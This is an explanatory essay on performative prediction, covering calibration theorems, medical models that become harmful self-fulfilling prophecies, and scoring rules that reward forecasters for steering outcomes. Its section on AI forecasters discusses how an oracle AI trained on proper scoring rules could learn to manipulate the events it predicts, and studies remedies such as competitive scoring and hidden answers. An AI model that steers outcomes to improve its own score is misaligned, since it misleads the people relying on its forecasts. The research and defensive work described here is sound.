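In machine learning, a predictor is a rule that turns facts about a case into a forecast. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two standards for predictors that influence outcomes. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain them:

- A predictor is performatively stable if no available alternative fits the data it produces better than it does.
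- A predictor is performatively optimal if no available alternative would do better when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

A stable forecast can differ from the optimal one, as with the patient whose chance of recovery is 0.6 + 0.25x, where x is her credence. A forecast of 0.80 is stable because it matches the chance it produces, but the optimal forecast is 0.95, which has the lowest expected penalty. The optimal forecast isn't stable because it produces a chance of about 0.84.

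With a single unrestricted forecast and a Brier penalty, the stable forecasts are the fixed points, and the optimal forecasts are those with the highest expected accuracy. The philosophers' dispute over whether to choose credences for their expected accuracy is therefore also a dispute about whether to judge forecasts by stability or optimality.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the gain from changing a predictor into learning, which is fitting the present data better, and steering, which is moving the data to where they are easier to predict. If the patient's chance stayed at 0.80, changing the forecast to 0.95 would raise the expected penalty by about 0.023. But the new forecast also changes her chance, which lowers the penalty by about 0.034, so the overall gain in accuracy comes entirely from steering.

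Optimality is much harder to check than stability, because an organisation has data only from the predictor it has used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data they produce never count against them.

### Passing every test on a chosen list

A response function with a jump may have no stable forecast of the usual kind. Perdomo proved in 2025 that one can still learn a predictor that passes a chosen list of calibration tests, however abruptly outcomes respond to forecasts. In the theorem, z is the known facts about a case, p is the forecast and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The forecast may affect y in any way, but it must not affect z. The theorem therefore does not cover borrowers who change their payment habits to look safer to a bank's model.

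A test gives each case a weight c(z, p) between −1 and 1. The predictor passes, with a tolerance of ε, if

|average of c(z, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε.

If c is 1 for everyone, the test compares the overall frequency with the average forecast. If c is 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else, it makes the same comparison among people over 60. Perdomo calls a predictor that passes every test in a list "performatively multicalibrated".

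The theorem converts a method for forecasting a sequence of cases into a predictor for new ones:

1. Take a forecasting method that keeps the sum of c(z, p) × (y − p) over n cases within some bound R(n) for every test on the list. It must do so even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.
2. Use the method on n real cases, and save the prediction rule it used for each.
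3. For every new case, pick one of the n saved rules at random and use its forecast.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting predictor passes every test with a tolerance of

R(n)/n + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n),

where m is the number of tests. A new case responds to its own forecast in the same way whichever step produced that forecast. The new predictor's average error is therefore the average error of the saved rules, which the first term limits. The second term allows for luck in the n cases.

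Suitable methods exist when the weights in the tests change continuously with the forecast. For these, Perdomo gives R(n) = √(nm). With ten tests and 95% confidence, the tolerance is about 0.04 after 100,000 cases and 0.012 after a million.

For each possible forecast, one such method, by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, adds up past errors, giving more weight to cases similar to the present one. It then chooses a forecast that makes the total zero, or uses 0 or 1 if there is none. No outcome can then push the accumulated errors much further from zero. Like logical induction, the method solves an equation that is continuous by construction, so it works even though the audience's response has a jump.

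If we use this method against the contrary rule with just two tests, one with a weight of 1 for every forecast and one with a weight of p, the first eight forecasts are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.62. By the thousandth day, they alternate between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. In the long run they converge to 1/2, and it snows on about half the days.

The next table shows the results for a predictor that has got very close and tosses a coin to choose between printing 49.9% and 50.1%. It always snows after 49.9% and never after 50.1%.

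| Weight the test gives to a forecast | Average of c × (y − p) | Passes with a tolerance of 0.01? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for every forecast | 0 | yes |
| the forecast itself | −0.0005 | yes |
| rises evenly from 0 at 40% to 1 at 60% | −0.0025 | yes |
| rises evenly from 0 at 49.9% to 1 at 50.1% | −0.25 | no |
| 1 below 50%, 0 otherwise | +0.25 | no |

The predictor could pass the steep test in the fourth row by moving its two forecasts closer together, but it would then fail a steeper test. No predictor can pass both of Belot's tests, the one in the last row and the matching one for forecasts of 50% or more. Perdomo's theorem doesn't contradict Belot's result, because the weights in Belot's tests jump at 50%.

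An ordinary calibration plot that groups forecasts from 45% to 55% would show perfect calibration. But anyone who knew the rule and saw the printed number could predict with certainty whether it would snow.

### Perfect calibration that explains nothing

Perdomo also proved that, for binary outcomes, a predictor that passes suitable tests is stable, meaning that rivals using the same facts can't do noticeably better on the data it produces. In the snow example, the coin-tossing predictor has a penalty of 0.251, while always saying 50% would have a penalty of 0.25.

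Stability doesn't make a predictor accurate. Perdomo shows this with an event whose chance is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 50%, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A predictor that randomly alternates between 50% and a number just above it can pass any chosen list of continuous tests. But this calibrated predictor explains none of the variation in the outcomes, since it gives almost the same forecast every time. Its penalty is about 0.25, which is close to the highest possible in this case, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have a penalty of only 0.01.

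Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. That doesn't follow from the example alone. A forecast of 1 is accurate because it makes the event 99% likely, and a forecast of 0 is accurate because it makes the event 1% likely. If the event is a bank failure, the two forecasts are equally accurate, but the forecast of 1 makes the failure almost certain. Perdomo acknowledges that part of the answer is to rethink what a prediction is for.

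*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) points out a related limit. Some users want a list of outcomes that includes the true one with a probability of, say, 90%. A perfectly multicalibrated predictor may not give them a useful list. If it only ever predicts a 50% chance of snow, the list has to contain both snow and no snow.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who survived had a higher forecast of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

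Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. These are the people with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the people it would help most. The following figures are invented, and assume equal numbers of both kinds of patient and no benefit for slow-growing tumours:

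| Policy | Survival with a slow-growing tumour | Survival with a fast-growing tumour | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

The model ranks patients better after the change because more of those it ranked low for survival now die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this can happen without extreme treatment effects, and that a fall in the AUC can be a good sign if the model leads doctors to help the patients with the worst prospects.

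A calibration check would have caught this problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. But calibration can also fail as a safeguard. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 30% to 60% for a group of patients, and doctors withhold it if a model forecasts survival below 50%. If the model forecasts 30% for these patients, doctors don't treat them and 30% survive. If it forecasts 60%, doctors treat them and 60% survive. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but 30 more patients in every hundred die with the lower one.

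The fatal forecast of 30% even scores better for accuracy, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) compared with 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) for the other forecast. It is therefore both performatively stable and performatively optimal.

If doctors treated these patients before they had the model, 60% survived, and a forecast of 30% was wrong until doctors acted on it by withholding treatment. The model might have produced that forecast because its developers trained it at a hospital that didn't offer the treatment. If doctors never treated these patients, the forecast was already right. In that case the model caused no additional deaths, but it makes a bad policy look justified.

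Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then for every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the choice of treatment doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. It could still help in other ways, such as helping a patient decide whether to see her family now. But a hospital shouldn't be reassured when a model meant to improve treatment stays calibrated.

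A model whose predictions help prevent bad outcomes can look worse calibrated than a useless one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that predict death with models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If a hospital gives extra care to patients with a predicted 40% risk of returning, and that care lowers the share who return to 20%, the forecasts look twice as high as they should be.

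*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a harmful forecast could persist. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, and a model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients in this group. Without ECMO, fewer of them may survive, which seems to confirm the forecast. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, nobody at the hospital would find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that doctors fail to learn even when the forecast doesn't change the outcome. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, they can't tell from her death whether she would have died anyway.

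### Checks that can reveal the harm

Three kinds of check look beyond the match between forecasts and outcomes. In the example with survival rates of 30% and 60%, they would give these results for a model that forecasts 30%:

| Check | If doctors used to treat these patients | If doctors never treated them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't | 30% survive with the model, 60% without it | 30% survive in both groups |
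| Vary the forecast at random | 30% survive after a low forecast, 60% after a high one | the same, if a high forecast persuades doctors to treat |
| Estimate survival under each action | 30% untreated, 60% treated | the same, if there are data on treated patients |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model, then compare patient outcomes between those with access and those without. This is more reliable than comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model, since other things may also have changed. But as the table shows, a trial of the model can't reveal a bad policy that doctors would follow even without the model, so detecting one requires a trial of the treatment.

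Researchers can measure the response function directly by varying the forecast. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions affect outcomes in this way. In medicine, it would usually be wrong to give doctors a deliberately low forecast that might lead them to withhold treatment. Researchers can more easily justify varying forecasts when nobody knows whether the treatment helps. They can also more easily justify comparing patients whose forecasts fall just above and just below the cut-off.

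Hospitals can also look for exceptions in their existing records. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large data sets may reveal decisions doctors made without a forecast, and patients they treated despite a poor one. These cases are useful for comparison but can mislead, because doctors who ignore a poor forecast may have seen something hopeful in the patient. Results from a small group may also not hold for the wider population. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find that in the worst case the people in a sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

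The third check replaces a single forecast with one for each action. The model would give a patient 30% without treatment and 60% with it, so her doctor could see how much the treatment is expected to help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this can also solve the problem of the contrary rule. In its simplified example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, and there will be many cases only if it doesn't. No single forecast is right, but a pair of forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, is right whatever the government does.

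This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and if nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. The first condition would fail if hearing the forecast made a patient lose hope and this affected her survival. Researchers also need a randomised trial, or records of everything relevant to the doctors' choices, to estimate survival under each action.

Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts about actions people might take from forecasts about actions they never take, which can't be checked against outcomes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of a group of patients will survive without treatment, but wrongly predicts that only 25% will survive with it. Doctors who trust the model will never treat these patients, and about 30% will survive, as predicted. Nobody will discover that the survival rate with treatment is actually 60% unless someone treats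 some of these patients anyway.

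## Asking for and scoring forecasts that move the outcome

Someone who commissions a forecast has to decide what to ask and how to pay the forecaster. If the forecast can't affect the outcome, paying by the Brier score is enough. If it can, the forecaster can lower her Brier penalty either by reporting a probability that matches the chance her report will produce, or by pushing that chance towards 0 or 1, where outcomes are easier to predict. These two aims usually conflict.

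### Why a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty

Suppose a government asks a forecaster for the chance of a petrol shortage next month and publishes her answer. A higher figure sends more drivers to fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. If she reports p, the chance is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3).

The only fixed point is 0.3, so an honest forecaster reports 30%. Her expected Brier penalty is the squared gap between her report p and the resulting chance f(p), plus f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

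| Report | Resulting chance | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.250 | 0.290 | 0.0016 | 0.2059 | 0.2075 |
| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | 0.2080 |
| 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | 0.2180 |

The total is 0.24 − 0.28p + 0.6p², which is lowest when p is about 0.233. She therefore does best by reporting 23.3%, even though she knows the chance will then be 28.7%.

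Slight dishonesty improves her score because the penalty for a small error is tiny. If she moves her forecast from 30% to 29%, it differs from the outcome's actual probability by 0.8 percentage points, and squaring that gap adds only 0.00006 to her expected penalty. The move also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the penalty by about 0.0008.

In this case her dishonesty happens to make a shortage slightly less likely. If the fixed point were 70%, her best report would be about 77%, which would make a shortage more likely. The score gives her an incentive to shift her report towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, regardless of what the government wants. This incentive also grows quickly with her influence. With a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the fixed point still at 30%, her best report is 0%, although the chance of a shortage would then be 18%.

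The government can't undo the distortion with a standard correction, because even the direction of the correction depends on how people respond. Chan found that forecasters exaggerate under the drift formula, as this one does, but shade their reports towards 50% under reversion, because extreme forecasts make the outcome harder to predict.

### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem affects every strictly proper rule and nearly every response function. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad class, with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the exceptions are fixed points at exactly 1/2, where a small change in the chance doesn't affect predictability, and fixed points where the response function is flat.

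They also limited the size of the error. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the chance is p. At the best report,

|p − f(p)| ≤ |slope of f| × |slope of G| / (curvature of G).

The slope of G measures what the forecaster gains by moving the chance, and its curvature measures what she loses by misstating it. For the Brier score, the ratio of slope to curvature is the distance between the report and 1/2. In the petrol example, her error is exactly equal to the limit, which is 0.2 × 0.267, or 0.053.

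By the formula, the error stays small if the rule's slope is always small compared with its curvature. With two outcomes this is possible if G grows exponentially. Suppose the government knows that the slope of f is at most 0.2, and chooses such a rule to keep the error within one percentage point. The petrol forecaster's best report is then 31.25%, and the chance is 30.25%. But under this rule the penalty for the same small misstatement is about 28 times as large when the chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half, and about nine million times as large at 90% as at 10%. A forecaster paid this way would have almost no reason to take care over unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that keeps the error within such tight limits has stakes that vary exponentially.

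With three or more outcomes, there isn't even an impractical rule. For any proper scoring rule and any small response strength, some response function of that strength leads to errors at least roughly proportional to it.

To see how large the errors might be, they simulated forecasters paid by the Brier score. With two outcomes, they used linear response functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points anywhere. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst error is half the slope, so a forecaster can be off by five percentage points at a slope of 0.1 and by almost 25 at a slope of 0.5. For steeper lines, the worst error falls because the chance follows the report so closely.

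For five outcomes, they randomly drew the chances that would result if the forecaster were certain of each one, and averaged these chances for less certain forecasts. They generated 1,000 response functions and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes. Error was measured as the square root of the summed squared errors across outcomes, and in the remaining 948 cases its mean was 0.10 and its median 0.076. An error of 0.10 could mean putting one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. These simulated forecasters had a lot of influence, since being certain of one outcome instead of another could completely change the chances. For a forecaster with less influence, the limit in the formula is a better guide than these averages.

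### AI systems as forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues were interested in a proposal to make advanced AI safer by building an "oracle AI", which would answer questions and make forecasts without pursuing goals of its own. Proper scoring rules are natural objectives for training an oracle, and developers already use the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, as a loss function for language models. If an oracle's forecasts of share prices affected what people bought, training it with a proper scoring rule would reward the forecasts that made prices easiest to predict.

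Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) gave such a system a name that others adopted. John_Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), considered a version whose model of the world happens to include the Predict-O-Matic itself.

Training a predictive system on records of the past doesn't reward influence, because no prediction can change those records. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways the problem could still arise. A system might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the systems that score best in deployment, and so select for influence without intending to. Or a system might learn from historical data to aim for good scores, and continue to do so once its predictions have effects. Hudson presents these as possibilities rather than observations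 of existing systems.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training such systems through a series of adjustments, each of which treats the current chances as given. The process can stop only at a fixed point, and the system has no incentive to prefer one fixed point over another. This removes the reward for steering within training, but people could still later select the systems whose forecasts steer most successfully. The process may also fail to settle, like Alice's revisions with her most reactive boss.

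A prediction market can have a similar effect with human forecasters. Each trader has little influence on the price, so she has little to gain by moving the outcome. Suppose the government publishes the average of ten forecasters' reports and pays each forecaster by the Brier score. Each report affects the chance only a tenth as much as a lone forecaster's would. If all ten report about 29.5%, none of them can expect a better score by changing only her own report. That is much closer to 30% than the lone forecaster's 23.3%, provided that no one controls several of the ten.

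### Paying only for the match

Chan's remedy is to pay forecasters a flat fee and fine them if an audit finds that they misreported. With a flat fee, a forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome predictable, so she only tries to avoid the fine. Combining the fine with a Brier score works less well, because a larger fine brings the forecaster's best report closer to the honest one but never makes the two equal.

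The audit must be more likely to catch larger misstatements, so the auditor needs an independent way to tell what the forecaster should have reported. Chan's standard is the chance before the forecast has any effect. That chance is the fixed point under drift but not under reversion. An audited forecaster would give the candidate an 80% chance, and the report would then lower that chance to 69%. Chan also sees no obvious way to fine an algorithm.

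Boeken and colleagues keep the score but try to remove the part that rewards predictability. In the petrol example, this means charging the forecaster only for the squared gap, which is zero at 30%. Nobody observes the chance directly, so the sponsor has to estimate the gap from several cases. If she gives a forecast of x in n separate cases and the event happens in a proportion h of them, she pays

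(h − x)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in h. On average the formula gives exactly the squared gap, even with only two cases, so any fixed point has the best expected score. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works whenever a correct forecast exists.

The method's weakness is that its scores are noisy. Reporting 23.3% instead of 30% would worsen the petrol forecaster's score by 0.0028 on average, but even with 100 cases, an honest forecaster's score would vary by about 0.003 from luck. The method therefore suits a hospital that forecasts for thousands of similar patients better than a government that wants to know about one election. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a good fixed point to a bad one, so a newspaper that used it would score equally well whether it forecast a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run.

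### Asking what would happen under each response

The sponsor can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, no single forecast could be right, but two forecasts could both be right if one assumed social distancing and the other assumed none. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures for several levels of future pollution.

As with the medical forecasts, this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else affects both. Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are also necessary for a guarantee when we know only which things affect which. Their proof supposes that the contrary rule operates along a route that avoids the response, such as frightened people staying at home whatever the government does. A real side effect may well be smooth enough to leave a fixed point, but the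 causal diagram alone can't guarantee one.

The responses also need enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what she would order. The forecaster can still influence the meal by predicting that she won't enjoy it, which may lead her to choose something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant removes this influence but produces many more options.

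### Why untaken options go unscored

Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new reason to lie, because the sponsor uses them to choose a response and then observes the outcome of only that one. In a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the sponsor chooses A and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she reports B honestly but says that A has only a 20% chance, the sponsor chooses B. Her expected penalty falls to about 0.19, and nobody discovers the lie because A is never tried.

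The same difficulty affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the sponsor chooses the option with the best forecast, and bets on the others are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

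If she honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind. The solar forecast is then never tested, so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to be paid for her correction, which lowers the expected Brier penalty by 1/9. Othman and Sandholm's forecaster wanted the more predictable option, while this trader wants the one the market has most misjudged, but both lead the sponsor to the worse choice.

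Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give traders a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The sponsor must also divide each score by the probability of the choice that led to it. Suppose the company tests the option that looks worse one time in 20. If the company always tested wind, a trader who falsely forecast zero for it would lower her score by 0.16 on average. If the company tests wind one time in 20 and multiplies the score by 20, the lie still lowers her score by 0.16 on average, and she no longer gains by changing the company's choice.

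Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. If students know that any question might be marked, and that a rarely marked question counts for more, they have no reason to neglect it.

The sponsor can make the chance of a bad choice very small, but it must then multiply the score for a one-in-1,000 choice by 1,000. A hospital can't withhold an effective treatment from even a few patients just to keep its forecaster honest. The company could at least run such a market in a familiar form, with traders buying and selling securities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to do this with the same expected payoffs as in the scoring-rule version, although the actual payouts may be distributed differently.

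Randomising isn't enough by itself. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores can fail even when a correct conditional forecast exists and every option has some chance of being chosen. In a simple example without randomising, option C has a 50% chance of success, option D has a 10% chance, and the sponsor chooses C unless the forecaster gives D exactly 20%. An honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.25. If she says 20% for D, her expected penalty falls to 0.10, even though the sponsor then chooses D and her forecast for it is wrong. No real sponsor behaves like this, but the example shows that no ordinary score can guarantee honesty against every possible way of responding to forecasts.

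### Paying for good results

A sponsor who takes the option with the best forecast can pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. The forecaster then wants the sponsor to choose the best option, so she has no reason to mislead. But she has little reason to get the numbers right, since she earns the same from any forecasts that lead to the same choice.

Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small proper score for the forecast about the option the sponsor takes. The score must be too small to make a worse option attractive. In the hospital example, 60% of patients survive with treatment and 30% without it, a gap of 0.3. The hospital could therefore pay the forecaster 1 if the patient survives, plus 0.25 × (1 − Brier penalty). If she is honest, the hospital treats the patient and her expected payment is 0.79. If she gets the hospital to withhold treatment, her expected payment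 is about 0.50. Under the Brier score alone, she did better when the hospital withheld treatment.

This seems the best remedy when the goal is as clear as survival. It requires the sponsor to put a number on every outcome and to know roughly how far apart the options are. Hudson points out that it can also fail if an outcome changes what the sponsor wants or her ability to report honestly how well things went. The forecast for the option not taken remains unscored, so a patient who wants to know what would happen if they refused treatment can't rely on that forecast.

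### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's proposal doesn't require the sponsor to put a value on outcomes. She asks at least two forecasters the same conditional questions, and pays each of them the difference between her own score and the average score of the others. For the option the sponsor takes, how unpredictable the outcome is affects everyone equally, so it cancels out. With two forecasters who report x and y when the chance is p, the first gains

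(y − p)² − (x − p)².

She can't increase this by steering the sponsor to an easier option, because her rival would find it easier too. Suppose the sponsor believes whichever forecast is more favourable to each option, and then takes the better one. With Othman and Sandholm's options, where the true chances are 50% for A and 25% for B, the results are:

| First forecaster says | Second forecaster says | Sponsor takes | First forecaster's expected gain |
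| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 50%, B 25% | A 50%, B 25% | A | 0 |
| A 20%, B 25% | A 50%, B 25% | A | −0.09 |
| A 50%, B 60% | A 50%, B 25% | B | −0.12 |
| A 20%, B 25% | A 20%, B 25% | B | 0 |

The last row isn't stable, because either forecaster could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the sponsor takes the best option and both forecasters forecast its outcome honestly. No other kind of scoring rule can achieve this while treating all outcomes alike. If the sponsor also wants honest forecasts for other options, she can choose among them at random. Unlike Chen and colleagues' company, she can leave out any that would be disastrous.

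Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice of action. Networks trained in the usual way became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the simulated user's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competitive training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate.

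The theory assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances, which is a serious limitation. Suppose one of them wrongly believes that solar has a 2/3 chance, while the other knows it is 1/3. A sponsor who trusts the more favourable forecast invests in solar. The better-informed forecaster profits from her rival's mistake, so she has no reason to prevent the bad investment. Hudson ran experiments that included forecasters that disagreed somewhat and found no dishonesty, but these forecasters were slightly different versions of the same network. Human experts, or AI systems from different companies, could differ much more.

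### Withholding or delaying the forecast

A sponsor can avoid all these arrangements by sealing the forecast until the outcome is known, so that it can't affect anything, and then applying the Brier score. This is a good way to test a forecaster's skill, but nobody can act on the forecast.

A milder version is to limit how far ahead people forecast. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that kept horizons short enough that changes in public health measures would have little effect on the numbers. Such forecasts are less useful to a government that has to decide on those measures.

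Another option is to withhold only some forecasts. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that an oracle AI should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. To train it, developers would hide some of its answers at random and score only those. The oracle then gains nothing from influencing readers, because the answers they see are never scored. But its forecasts describe what happens when nobody reads them. If the chance of a petrol shortage is 25% when the government publishes nothing, the oracle should answer 25%, even though publishing that answer raises the chance to 29%.

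A sponsor who asks for a warning may want this. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the prophet Jonah's prediction that Nineveh would be destroyed, after which the inhabitants repented and the city survived. Levmore also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that people's likely response to disaster warnings may discourage politicians from giving them. Scoring Jonah's forecast against what happened would give him the worst possible score. It would have been safer for him to forecast what would happen if Nineveh didn't repent, but nobody could have scored that forecast because Nineveh did repent.
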